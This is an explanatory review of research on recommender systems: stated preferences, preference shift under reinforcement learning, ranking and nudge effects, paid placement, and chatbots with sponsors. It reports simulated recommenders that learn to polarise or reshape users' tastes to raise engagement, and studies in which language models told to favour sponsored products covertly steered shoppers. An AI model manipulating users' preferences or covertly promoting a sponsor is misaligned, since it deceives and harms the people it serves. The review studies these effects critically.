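Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more than survey answers. Milli and colleagues mention two reasons: answers may predict behaviour poorly, and people may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Someone who describes her ideal feed may name documentaries and foreign news because she thinks she ought to want them, then skip them when they appear. Her answer isn't obviously more authentic than her behaviour, because if she watches dog videos after a long day at work, she may be choosing what she needs.

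Kim and colleagues asked participants to design a feed for a fictional person, partly so that participants would feel less pressure to look good. But asking what an ideal feed should contain invites people to say what others ought to read.

People may also be unable to describe what they want, even when they answer honestly. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that users don't anticipate the decisions a feed involves. A request for "funny posts" leaves open whether political satire counts and how much sarcasm is too much. Many people discover their answer only when they see a post they dislike. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) adds that wishes can be unsettled or conflicting and that they change over time, so preferences entered once on a settings page can go out of date. People may even wish they wanted different things.

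These objections make it risky to replace engagement with a single questionnaire, but they are less of a problem for methods that help people work out what they want and then let them see the result.

### Feeds built from interviews

Popowski and colleagues tested one such method with 400 people. Everyone began by writing a description of the feed they wanted. Half were then interviewed by a language model, which asked about the purpose of the feed, its topics, and the qualities that would make a post welcome or unwelcome. The other half received written guidance on what to consider and revised their descriptions themselves. The researchers used the descriptions to select and rank real posts from the social network Bluesky, and participants compared the feed from their first description with the feed from their second:

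| Method | Preferred the new feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written guidance | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The interviews often revealed something simple that the person had forgotten to mention. One participant had asked for sports news in general and got mostly soccer. After the interviewer asked which leagues mattered, the feed focused on American football, baseball, basketball and mixed martial arts, and the participant liked it much better. Across all interviewed participants, the share of posts they approved of rose from 50 to 56 per cent, and the share they disapproved of fell from 28 to 22 per cent.

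Some people found the new, more detailed feed repetitive, and very specific requests could rule out most of the available posts. The interview also seems to have made people harder to please, since those who had been interviewed gave lower ratings even to posts from their original feed. Both feeds came from written descriptions, so the experiment shows that an interview improves on an unaided description, but not that people would prefer the result to an ordinary engagement-based feed.

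### Feeds ranked by chosen values

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let people rank posts by broad values instead of topics. The 19 values came from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and included caring, achievement, tradition and pleasure. A language model rated how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6. Users gave each value a weight between −1 and 1, and a post's score was the weighted sum of its ratings. If a user gives caring a weight of 1, power a weight of −0.5 and every other value 0, a post rated 5 for caring and 2 for power scores 5 − 1 = 4.

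The researchers applied this to posts from participants' own X feeds in 2025. They did not ask which feed people preferred. They tested whether people could recognise the value-ranked feed when it appeared next to X's own ranking without a label, where guessing would succeed half the time:

| Experiment | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| 141 people, feed ranked by one value important to them | 76.1% |
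| 250 people, feed ranked by weights they set themselves | 63.4% |
| The same 250: those who changed one weight | 72.6% |
| The same 250: those who changed more than one | 61.5% |

People could usually see the effect of a single value, but often failed to recognise a feed that combined several of their choices. This is a problem for any system that relies on users to adjust their own settings, because they cannot correct a change without seeing what it did.

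Among the 47 people who could adjust all 19 weights, the new order had an average rank correlation of 0.06 with X's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as evidence that current rankings do not reflect the values users want to see. But a random shuffle would also have a correlation of about zero, so the figure shows only that the order changed a great deal. X had also chosen all the posts, so the new feeds still drew on content selected largely for engagement.

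### Do people watch what they ask for?

The strongest test of a stated preference is whether people use what they asked for once they have it. Barua and colleagues offer some early evidence from Compass, a browser extension for YouTube Shorts. Users tell it what they want to see more of or avoid, and it asks them brief questions as they browse. It then adds and removes videos, and simulates viewing behaviour to steer YouTube's own recommendations. In a ten-day study, 15 people used either Compass or a version that changed the feed only when they took the initiative:

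| | Wanted videos as a share of the feed | Wanted videos as a share of viewing time |
|---|---|---|
| Compass | 49.3% | 58.7% |
| Comparison version | 20.3% | 21.0% |

The videos Compass users had asked for made up a larger share of their viewing time than of their feed. If users had named topics only because they sounded worthwhile, they would probably have skipped many of those videos. The study was very small, though, and the frequent questions may have encouraged people to watch what they had said they wanted.

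Compass users also revised their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times in the other group, even though the other group's feeds matched their wishes less well. This suggests that a feed can stop matching what people want without them doing much to correct it, and that low use of a platform's controls is poor evidence that people are satisfied.

Platforms already make some use of stated preferences, though engagement still dominates their rankings. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms predict how users would answer survey questions about a post and include those predictions in their rankings. They also agreed that this can make users more likely to keep coming back, which gives companies a commercial reason to do it.

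## How a learning system can change its users' preferences

What people see can change what they want, although ranking by clicks and ranking by survey answers both treat a user's preferences as something for the platform to discover. A preference shift is a change in a user's wants caused by the system's selections. For example, someone with no interest in chess may come to love it after watching a few good videos, and a survey taken afterwards would record only the new enthusiasm.

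Changes to users' preferences are often welcome. The worry is that a system can raise engagement by moving users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy, even if nobody designed it to.

### Two topics and ten items

Suppose a system can fill ten places in a feed with topic A or topic B. Topic A always yields 0.5 units of engagement per item. Topic B yields 0.3 at first, but the user grows more interested each time she sees it, so the figure rises by 0.1 with each showing, up to 0.9:

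| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Topic B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 6.9 |

A system that maximises engagement with only the next item chooses A, because 0.5 is more than 0.3. It makes the same choice every time, so she never develops a taste for B. A system that maximises total engagement over ten items chooses B. The total from B is lower than the total from A at first, equal after five items and 1.9 higher after ten.

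By the user's original tastes, each B item is worth only 0.3, so the ten are worth 3.0, compared with 5.0 for A. The platform would record her engagement tripling, which looks like a success.

Systems that plan ahead usually rely on reinforcement learning, which trains a system to choose actions that raise a total reward over time. The total normally gives later rewards less weight:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

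Here each r is the engagement from one item, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0, only the next item counts. If the example continued forever, B would have the higher total once γ exceeded about 0.69.

The designers only have to choose the reward and the discount factor. During training, the system tries different sequences, and the algorithm makes those that begin with B more likely because they lead to more engagement later. The system needs no concept of taste and no aim of changing it. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) traces two causal routes from a recommendation to the reward. Engineers intend the first, in which a good recommendation gets a click. In the second, a recommendation changes the user's interests, and the new interests produce clicks later. Clicks from both routes count toward the same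 total reward, so training can strengthen either route.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that some tastes might yield more engagement in practice because there is more content to match them, or because people with strong tastes engage more than people with mild ones. Long-horizon training is already in use. The paper cites work by YouTube and Meta, among others, that improved the performance of real systems.

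### A simulation of changing tastes

Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users. In their model, a user's tastes are a list of numbers, u, and an item's content is another list, x. The user's engagement with the item is x·u, the sum of the products of matching numbers, which is high when the item suits the user. For the experiments, they simplified this by treating tastes as a direction on a circle. A user at 130° engages most with items near 130° and least with items on the opposite side.

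At each step the recommender offers a selection of items, and the user picks one according to this rule:

P(user picks x) ∝ (share of x in the selection) × exp(β x·u)

The number β measures how consistently the user picks what suits her. After each step, a simulated user's tastes can drift towards ones she expects the feed to satisfy, though she also gives some weight to her current tastes. The researchers also made β depend on the user's position on the circle, with peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. Users near a peak choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. All the users started near 130°.

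A real platform cannot observe tastes, so Carroll and colleagues also tried to infer them from choices. They trained a transformer on 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each. The model uses a user's history to estimate the probability of each possible taste at the next step. The rule above converts that estimate into a predicted choice, and training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the choices users made. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they take a selection from it, simulate the user's choice, add both to the history and repeat.

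The method depends heavily on the assumed choice rule. Suppose a cooking video and a football video appear equally often, and a user gets 1 unit from cooking and 0 from football. She picks cooking 73 per cent of the time if β is 1, and 98 per cent if β is 4. But someone with a β of 1 who gets 4 units from cooking would also pick it 98 per cent of the time, so we can't tell from choices alone whether a person has a stronger taste or chooses more consistently. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different preferences can fit the same choices, but their estimates remained fairly accurate in simulation when they deliberately used a somewhat wrong rule.

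### Measuring distance from "safe shifts"

Carroll and colleagues do not try to define a bad change in tastes. They pick a few changes that they trust not to be especially harmful, which they call safe shifts, and measure how far a recommender departs from them:

D = Σₜ (xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ)

For each item the user chose, this distance is the item's value under her current tastes minus its value under the tastes she would have had with the safe shift. In the two-topic example, if the safe shift is no change, the distance is 6.9 − 3.0 = 3.9 for the system that chooses B and 0 for the one that chooses A.

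The researchers consider unchanged tastes a crude standard, since people's tastes develop anyway. They therefore add a "natural shift", the way tastes would develop if the recommender picked items at random. The random feed is a rough substitute for the ideal comparison, which would be with someone who could see and take in everything available. In the example, a feed that chose between A and B by tossing a coin would also raise her interest in B, but about half as fast. Judged by the tastes she would develop with that feed, the ten B items would be worth about 5.2, and the distance falls to 1.7.

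They then trained recommenders with a penalty for departing from the safe shifts. The reward for these recommenders was the sum of an item's value by current tastes, by initial tastes and by natural-shift tastes. The table gives the total value of the items that the simulated users chose:

| Recommender | By current tastes (engagement) | By initial tastes | By natural-shift tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
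| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31 per cent more engagement than the short-horizon one, but its items had slightly negative value when judged by the users' initial tastes. It moved users' tastes away from where they started and concentrated them in one region of the circle. The short-horizon recommender did the same to a lesser degree even though it was not rewarded for later engagement, so a system can shift tastes without any incentive to do so.

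The penalty worked, but it reduced engagement by 30 per cent for the long-horizon recommender. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. A company might disagree, since Kuaishou's engineers were satisfied with a gain of 0.1 per cent in watch time.

These figures come from recommenders trained and scored with full knowledge of how the simulated users worked. When the researchers used their inferred model instead, they overestimated the value of the unpenalised long-horizon recommender's items, judged by users' initial tastes, at 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. The estimates still ranked the penalised version higher, which is what a platform would need to choose between the two.

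Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a setting in which long-horizon training would exploit the incentive to change users' preferences. Their results show that the mechanism can work, but not how often it operates on real platforms.

### Polarising users to please them later

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a news recommender that makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They trained it on five simulated users. The "strong left" user begins with a 40 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking either of the others. Showing partisan users an article from the opposing side raises their chance of clicking articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75 per cent. This rule is a great simplification of the studies it is based on, in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

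The recommender used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the total future reward from each available action. For the left-wing users, it learned a strategy with three phases:

- In roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed left-wing and centrist articles, and the responses revealed what kind of user it was dealing with.
- In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, which the user seldom clicked.
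- In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing articles to a user who was now keener on them.

The recommender learned the same strategy for right-wing users, with the political sides reversed. It recommended centrist articles to the centrist user, whose tastes it could not shift. It also used the same strategies on partisan users who were not part of its training.

A rough calculation shows how this can increase total clicks. Each right-wing article shown to the strong-left user loses 0.3 expected clicks, because she clicks it 10 per cent of the time and would have clicked a left-wing one 40 per cent of the time. If eight such articles raised her click rate on left-wing articles to the 75 per cent maximum, the system would lose 2.4 expected clicks. It would then gain 0.35 on each of the next 15 left-wing articles, or 5.25 in all.

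For comparison, Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote a simple policy that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It earned similar rewards without deliberately polarising anyone, but the learning algorithm settled on the polarising strategy each time they retrained it. Training may therefore miss an acceptable alternative even when one exists with similar engagement.

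This too is a simulation, and its polarising effect is an assumption. Experiments on X have tested whether real feeds change political opinions.

### Incentives that stay hidden until training changes

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, show that making a system look only at the next item can fail as a safeguard. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data, for instance by changing its users or driving some of them away. They say an incentive is present whenever some behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive were absent. In the two-topic example, the incentive to show B is present, but hidden from the system that looks one item ahead.

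They tested this with a simple game in which a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. A program that learns only from the current round's reward should defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and periodically replaces the worst fifth with altered copies of the best. Each copy still learned only from the current round. But copies that happened to cooperate also earned points from having cooperated before, so they scored higher and were copied more often. Cooperation became common in large populations. Q-learning could also fail without population-based training. In three of five runs with a discount factor of zero, the program kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of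 the time.

Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news site. Showing a topic in the top position always increased the user's interest in it, so interests would change even under ordinary training. Users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Compared with ordinary training, population-based training made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner, and it also made users' interests change faster and further. This additional change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60 per cent, perhaps because less accurate ones couldn't exploit the incentive.

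Companies could create the same problem with A/B tests. Suppose a platform runs several short-horizon rankers for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement. A ranker that happens to make its users easier to please will get more engagement later in the month, so the platform may keep it, even though its reward gave it no incentive to change users and its designers didn't intend it to.

One possible remedy is to keep moving the programs between groups of users, so that no program benefits from the changes it caused. Krueger and colleagues found that this largely solved the problem in their simple tests but did not work well on the simulated news site.

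### Why learning and changing look alike in logs

Suppose a woman finishes 30 per cent of the woodworking videos in her feed in March and 60 per cent in June. She may have become fonder of woodworking. Or her tastes may not have changed, and the system may have learned that she likes hand tools and dislikes power tools. In both cases, the log records that she finished a larger share of the videos she was offered, and the system's predictions improve.

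She may also have worked out that finishing a video brings more like it, and be letting videos play to train her feed. The qualitative study *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (2021) found that people understand recommenders well enough to predict what the systems will do, and suggests that this knowledge may change the feedback people give.

The behaviour in the log also depends on which items people saw, where those items appeared and how popular they were, as *PRISM* (2026), a paper on shopping searches, points out. Recording more data does not necessarily help. In *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025) argue that common engineering practices, such as dividing a system into separate modules, lead models to ignore data that the platform has recorded. Ignoring this data can bias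 estimates of a recommendation's effect, much as if nobody had collected it.

An experiment could distinguish a change in users' tastes from an improvement in the recommender's selections. A platform would show more woodworking videos to a randomly chosen group of users for two months, then show all users the same woodworking videos, picked at random. If the first group watched more of these videos, better selection could not explain the difference, because the recommender had not selected them. To rule out the possibility that users were watching videos to influence their future recommendations, researchers could also ask both groups to choose videos somewhere that does not affect their feeds.

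Kuaishou's random videos are a small step towards this, since some users saw more of a given topic by chance. But each user saw only about 43 random videos on average, among thousands of ordinary ones, so any effect on their tastes would be hard to detect.

*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes drawing similar comparisons from everyday use. Many systems already choose what to show partly at random. If the log also recorded a particular item that the system might have shown instead, and the relative probability of the two, researchers could treat each such choice as a small experiment. The method estimates the effects of content features. To detect a lasting change in taste, researchers would also need to follow what people chose later.

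A field experiment can appear to have changed users' preferences when it has only corrected the recommender's estimate of them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) studies a temporary intervention that showed users more of one category than the recommender normally would. The feed remained different after the intervention ended, and the paper attributes this to what the recommender learned from the users' responses. A recommender that underestimates someone's interest in a category seldom shows it, and so gets little data that could correct the estimate. The intervention supplied that data. To distinguish this effect from a change in users' tastes, a platform could leave responses from the intervention out of the recommender's training, since the lasting change that the paper describes depends on including them.

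### Attempts to detect the effect in real data

Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, built a benchmark to test whether a recommender gets more clicks by understanding users or by exploiting their weaknesses. They first show each simulated user every item, one at a time, to find the user's favourites. They then train a recommender on the users' responses and have it serve the same users. If clicks rise but a smaller share of them go to the original favourites, they count this as manipulation. They separately measure preference shift by comparing each user's ranked favourites before and after, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap).

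In one test, users choose between forms of transport that differ in price and travel time. The favourite is fast but expensive. A cheaper, slower option becomes more attractive if it appears next to a decoy that is worse than it on both price and time. Moving this pair to the top of the list raised the click rate from 25.6 to 26.4 per cent, while the favourite's share of clicks fell from 50 to 24 per cent.

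This loss is less serious than it sounds because the user barely preferred the favourite in the first place. Shown alone, it had a 52.5 per cent chance of a click, compared with 50 per cent for the option that replaced it. The measure counts this the same as losing an option the user strongly preferred. The decoy also steers a single choice without changing the user's underlying tastes, so it is not an example of preference shift.

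In tests with several rounds, recommenders that used a user's recent behaviour shifted preferences more, and a smaller share of clicks went to the user's original favourites. The published version, *Understanding or Manipulation* (2024), concludes that a high click rate does not necessarily mean a better understanding of what users initially preferred.

Two of the benchmark's four tests are called "real-world", but they use simulators built from real data. Only a simulated user can rate every item in advance without being influenced by rating them. The benchmark is useful for comparing algorithms before release, but it can't show that any algorithm has changed a real person's tastes.

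Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, used about 51 million Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 to test a theory that companies make users' tastes harder to change so that users become more predictable. The study's measure, Barrier-to-Exit, applies when someone's ratings in a category such as thrillers go from unusually high to unusually low for that person. It is the sum of the ratings the person gave in between, each weighted by how well the book fits the category. A larger total suggests that it took more effort to signal a change of taste.

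Barrier-to-Exit rose by about 1.8 per cent a year, or 43 per cent over two decades, after adjusting for how many ratings each person gave during the change. Rystrøm says this is not a "smoking gun". The analysis covers about 50,000 unusually active reviewers out of some 15 million, and it has few observations from the early years. Amazon's recommendations probably depend more on browsing and purchases than on ratings. The analysis also has no comparison group without the recommender, so the rise could reflect changes in the books on sale or in the kind of people who write reviews.

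Rystrøm describes an earlier study of MovieLens by Nguyen and colleagues, in which the films users saw became slightly less varied over time. Variety fell less among people who followed the site's recommendations than among those who did not.

None of these studies establishes that a commercial recommender has shifted real users' tastes to make them easier to satisfy. The simulations give good reasons to look for the effect, but the data available to outsiders are poorly suited to finding it.

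### Is any baseline neutral?

People's tastes change all the time as they grow older, make friends and see advertisements, so a critic can object that there is no neutral path for a recommender to divert them from. A chronological feed also shapes tastes, and the effect of a random one depends on what is in the catalogue. *To Recommend or Not* (2022) notes that, in practice, researchers lack a credible picture of a world without recommenders to compare with ours, so it compares mathematical models of the two worlds instead.

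The choice of baseline can decide the result, as the two-topic example illustrates:

| Tastes used to judge the items | Ten A items | Ten B items |
|---|---|---|
| Her original tastes | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Tastes she would develop with a random feed | 5.0 | about 5.2 |
| Tastes she develops as she watches B | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| Her tastes at the end of ten B items | 5.0 | 9.0 |

Only her original tastes favour A. If those always took priority, nobody could ever benefit from acquiring an interest.

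Carroll and colleagues concede much of this. They do not want a system that tries to keep people as they are, and they treat a large distance from the safe shifts as a reason to investigate, accepting that some harmless recommenders will look suspicious. This is a reasonable use of an imperfect baseline. But they go further with their penalised recommender by building the baseline into its reward, where it affects what people see.

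Kasirzadeh and Evans propose a test that doesn't require knowing how a user's tastes would otherwise have developed. They ask whether the same training would have produced different recommendations if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. In that case, B would stay at 0.3 and the long-horizon system would choose A. In the actual example it chooses B, so it is exploiting its influence on her tastes, which they call user tampering. The test doesn't determine whether the change is bad for the user. A music app that introduces difficult jazz early, because listeners come to love it, would also meet the definition.

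Krueger and colleagues make a related distinction between removing a system's incentive to change preferences and giving it an incentive to preserve them. If the system has neither incentive, people remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence, and the platform does not have to decide which tastes are natural. This answers the objection as far as incentives go, but it does not address accidental influence, such as that of the short-horizon recommender in Carroll and colleagues' simulation.

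A platform can compare two feasible designs without a neutral baseline. It could randomly assign people to a long-horizon or a short-horizon recommender and measure how their tastes differ a year later. Neither group would show what tastes people would have if left alone, but the difference between the groups would be a consequence of the platform's choice of recommender. Judging which group was better off would be harder, because each might be content with the tastes it had acquired.

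## How platforms, sellers and organised groups steer choices through ranking

A platform can move items up or down a list to change what people choose without changing their tastes. It can rank items by its own interests as well as by predictions about the user. Outsiders can also influence the order because they supply some of the clicks, ratings and reports that the predictions rely on.

### What a place near the top is worth

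Items at the top of a feed usually get the most clicks, but this may be partly because the system puts the most appealing items there. To separate the effect of position from that of appeal, researchers have to show people the same item in different places. Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Ranking Effect* with Reddit's popular feed, which collects posts from many communities and is the default page for visitors who haven't logged in.

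They captured five sets of ten posts in July 2025. For each set they made ten versions, moving every post along one place each time, so that each post appeared at every rank with almost the same neighbours. Each of 585 US Reddit users saw three sets and had two minutes per set to pick one to three posts to read.

Participants picked the first post in about 36 per cent of the feeds they saw, and the ninth in about 22 per cent. Being in the lower half of the list rather than in first place reduced a post's odds of being picked by roughly 40 per cent. Odds are the ratio of picks to non-picks, so picks themselves fell by less, about a third.

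Only 27 of the 585 participants said that position had influenced them, while 94 per cent mentioned a post's content. Interest in a post's topic raised the odds of picking it by about 40 per cent, but moving a post from the lower half to the top raised them by more. Rank had no detectable effect on how relevant, trustworthy or well made people thought a post was, so it seems to have influenced their choices without changing their opinion of the posts.

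The participants saw short, static lists and had to pick something. On a live feed, many people would stop scrolling before the tenth post, so the effect of rank could be larger.

Position can also distort the recommender's estimates of appeal. If it used these picks without correcting for position, it would rate the first post as 1.6 times as appealing as the ninth, although the same posts rotated through both places. It would then tend to keep the first post where it was. Engineers can correct for this, but to measure the effect of position they need some variation in the order that doesn't depend on quality.

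Chan and colleagues also tested the effect of displaying popularity by showing upvote and comment counts to some participants and hiding them from others. They detected no effect, but their estimates were imprecise. All the posts were already popular, so the counts may have done little to distinguish them. Displayed popularity had more influence in an earlier experiment they cite, in which Salganik and colleagues set up several copies of an online music market. Showing download counts and ranking songs by popularity made success more unequal, and quality only partly explained how well a song did.

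### Nudges built into a ranking

Jesse and Jannach (2020), in *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems*, collected 87 kinds of nudge from the research literature and sorted them into four groups:

| Group | Number | What the designer changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision information | 45 | What people see about the options | Highlighting one product |
| Decision structure | 23 | How the options are arranged | Order, defaults |
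| Decision assistance | 8 | Help with carrying out intentions | Reminding people of a goal |
| Social decision appeal | 11 | Social and emotional cues | Showing what others chose |

An ordinary recommender already uses several of these. It puts some options in order, hides the rest, and often shows what other people bought or liked. A default goes further than a high position because people get it by doing nothing, as with the next video when autoplay is on. Defaults work partly through inertia and partly because people are reluctant to give up what they already have.

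Of 11 studies that measured whether nudges in recommenders changed behaviour, eight found that at least one nudge did and three found no significant effect. Many of the studies were small. In one that tried to steer people towards more secure networks, colour-coding the options changed people's choices but reordering them did not, and doing both had the strongest effect. Another found that order mattered much less in a grid than in a list, so the Reddit result may not apply to a page of product tiles.

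Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term "nudge", meant it for changes that help people make better decisions. Companies use the same techniques to sell things. Jesse and Jannach point out that a product Amazon marks as "Amazon's Choice" isn't always clearly the best one for the buyer. They also doubt that any presentation of options is entirely neutral, since one option has to come first.

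### Boosting videos that told people to go to sleep

A platform can also promote an item by adding a fixed amount to its score. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports an experiment with such a boost on a Chinese short-video app with more than 400 million daily users. To reduce late-night viewing, the company had 28 celebrities record short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and time for bed.

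From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the app raised the scores of these videos for a randomly chosen 10 per cent of users between 1 and 5 a.m.:

Score = f(user, video, context) + b

Here f is the usual score and b is the boost, whose size the company kept secret. Suppose a video needs a score of 0.55 to enter the feed and a reminder scores 0.52. A boost of 0.04 lifts the reminder to 0.56, so it displaces another video. The boost stopped once a user had received one reminder, so it changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos an average user receives in a day.

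The researchers compared 100,000 users from the boosted group with 100,000 from the rest. About 18 per cent of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the others. During the campaign, the boosted group's late-night use was 14.75 per cent higher and its total use was 2.18 per cent higher. Average use was about 1.8 hours a day, so the difference in total use was a little over two minutes a day. The effects were small, at 0.06 and 0.02 standard deviations, but they were the opposite of what the company had said it wanted.

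The difference shrank after the campaign but did not disappear. These estimates use weekly totals, so the figures for the campaign week differ slightly from the daily ones:

| Week | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 week later | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 4 weeks later | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 8 weeks later | +3.6% | No detectable difference |

These averages include the majority of the boosted group, who never received a reminder. For people who received one because of the boost, the researchers estimate that late-night use rose by 93 per cent during the campaign. That figure is relative to an average that includes people who never use the app at night. People who received a reminder were already up late, so the percentage increase over their own usual viewing was probably smaller.

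### Why did late-night use rise?

The researchers think the system had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity content and learned from their responses to the reminders. After the campaign, it used what it had learned to choose videos that kept them in the app longer.

Several findings fit this account. As the boosted group's feeds changed, categories that often appeared alongside celebrity content tended to gain the most. The effect persisted after the reminders stopped, whereas a novelty effect should have soon faded. If the reminders had made people fonder of the app as a whole, use of its live streams, which were outside the ranking the company had boosted, should also have risen, but it did not.

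After the reminders, people became more likely to watch recommended videos in almost every category, with no clear link to how closely the category was related to celebrities. If the reminders had worked as advertisements for celebrities, the increase should have been larger for celebrity-related videos. The broad increase suggests that the system had improved at picking videos within each category, although the researchers can't fully rule out that the reminders made people keener on short videos in general.

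Other results provide weaker support. In the eight weeks after the campaign, celebrity entertainment made up about 2.04 per cent of the boosted group's recommendations, compared with 2.03 per cent for the others. Even if the whole difference came from people who received a reminder because of the boost, celebrity entertainment would have made up only about 2.10 per cent of their recommendations. The share for games rose more, from 3.92 to about 4.07 per cent. The researchers expected the largest change among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates followed that pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

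A change in people's routines could explain part of the result. Someone who stays up to watch a favourite singer may be awake at the same time the next night. If the app shows more games and anime at 2 a.m. than at noon, her feed would change because of when she watches, even if the system had learned nothing about her. Comparing recommendations made at the same hour would help test this.

Because users were assigned at random, the evidence that the boost increased use is strong. The reason for the increase is less certain, because the researchers did not observe the updates to the recommender. The reminders may have helped a few people. Among users who had not opened the app at night in the week before the campaign, the boosted group used it slightly less at night, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

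### Paid placement and a platform's own goods

Platforms use similar boosts for sponsored videos and for the influencers they work with. A shop can do the same with a score that combines the buyer's interests with its own:

S = v + c × m

Here v is the predicted value of a product to the buyer, m is what the platform earns from a sale, and c is the weight that the platform gives to its earnings. Suppose a shopper is looking for a kettle:

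| | Value to buyer | Platform earns | Score if c = 0 | Score if c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle A, from an independent seller | 0.80 | $1 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Kettle B, the platform's own brand | 0.70 | $4 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Kettle B moves into first place once c exceeds about 0.033, although the buyer would prefer kettle A. The calculation is the same whether the extra $3 is profit on the platform's own product or a fee from another seller. Jesse and Jannach note that some providers balance profit against consumer value in this way. A provider has reason to limit the weight on profit, because customers who get poor suggestions may stop trusting them.

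A "Sponsored" label can show shoppers that a seller paid for its position, but they see no sign when a platform's ranking gives weight to its own profit. Outsiders also find this weighting hard to prove, because a platform's own kettle, for example, might rank first for being cheaper or arriving sooner. The clearest test would be to run the same ranking with the weight on profit set to zero, which requires access to the platform's system.

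The same conflict of interest can arise in a tool that people install to protect themselves. Gamba and colleagues recount that in 2011 the company behind Adblock Plus began to let through advertisements that met its criteria for being unobtrusive. It made this the default and charged larger advertisers for inclusion. Users who disliked the arrangement could switch to uBlock Origin, which has no such programme, if they knew about it.

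Google helped found the industry group that published standards for acceptable advertisements in 2017, and since 2019 its Chrome browser has filtered out advertisements that break them. Google is also the largest seller of the advertising that the standards cover, so it has a say over both its own advertisements and its competitors'. This doesn't show that it treats rivals unfairly.

### When an assistant has a sponsor

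A shopper who asks a chatbot which laptop to buy may get one or two suggestions and reasons to buy them, instead of a page of results. A sponsor could therefore influence both which products she hears about and how the chatbot describes them.

Advertising has already reached these products. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google introduced advertisements in its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results, on desktop computers in May 2025. OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly earning revenue at a rate of about $100 million a year. A company can show advertisements in an assistant without letting sponsors influence the assistant's own answers.

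*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested what happens when a sponsor does have that influence. Its two randomised studies had 2,012 participants and used five leading language models in a realistic shopping task. The conditions ranged from ordinary placement in search results to a chatbot that covertly promoted sponsored products. The chatbots were highly effective at steering people to those products, and most participants did not realise they were being steered.

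Adding "Sponsored" labels was not enough to make the persuasion apparent. The researchers suggest that people may have noticed the labels but not connected them to what the chatbot said. The labels marked products as sponsored but did not indicate that the chatbot's arguments were part of the promotion.

A more direct warning may work better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 people discussed policy issues with a chatbot. One group saw a label identifying the chatbot as an AI, another saw a disclosure that it was meant to persuade them, and a third saw neither. The disclosure reduced persuasion. The label could add little information, since 98 per cent of the third group already knew that they were talking to a chatbot.

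Afterwards, 79 per cent of the people who were shown the disclosure remembered it, as did 98 per cent of those shown the AI label. But almost 30 per cent of people in the group without a label also said they had seen one, so these figures probably overstate how many people noticed the disclosure or label at the time. The study concerned politics, and nobody has shown that the same disclosure would protect buyers.

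Users may be able to protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* tested 12 language models instructed to favour sponsored products and found that a short request for a table could counter the sponsored recommendation. A table may help because it puts the alternatives side by side, which makes it harder to leave out a cheaper one. But users have to suspect a problem before they think of asking.

### Fake ratings and coordinated reports

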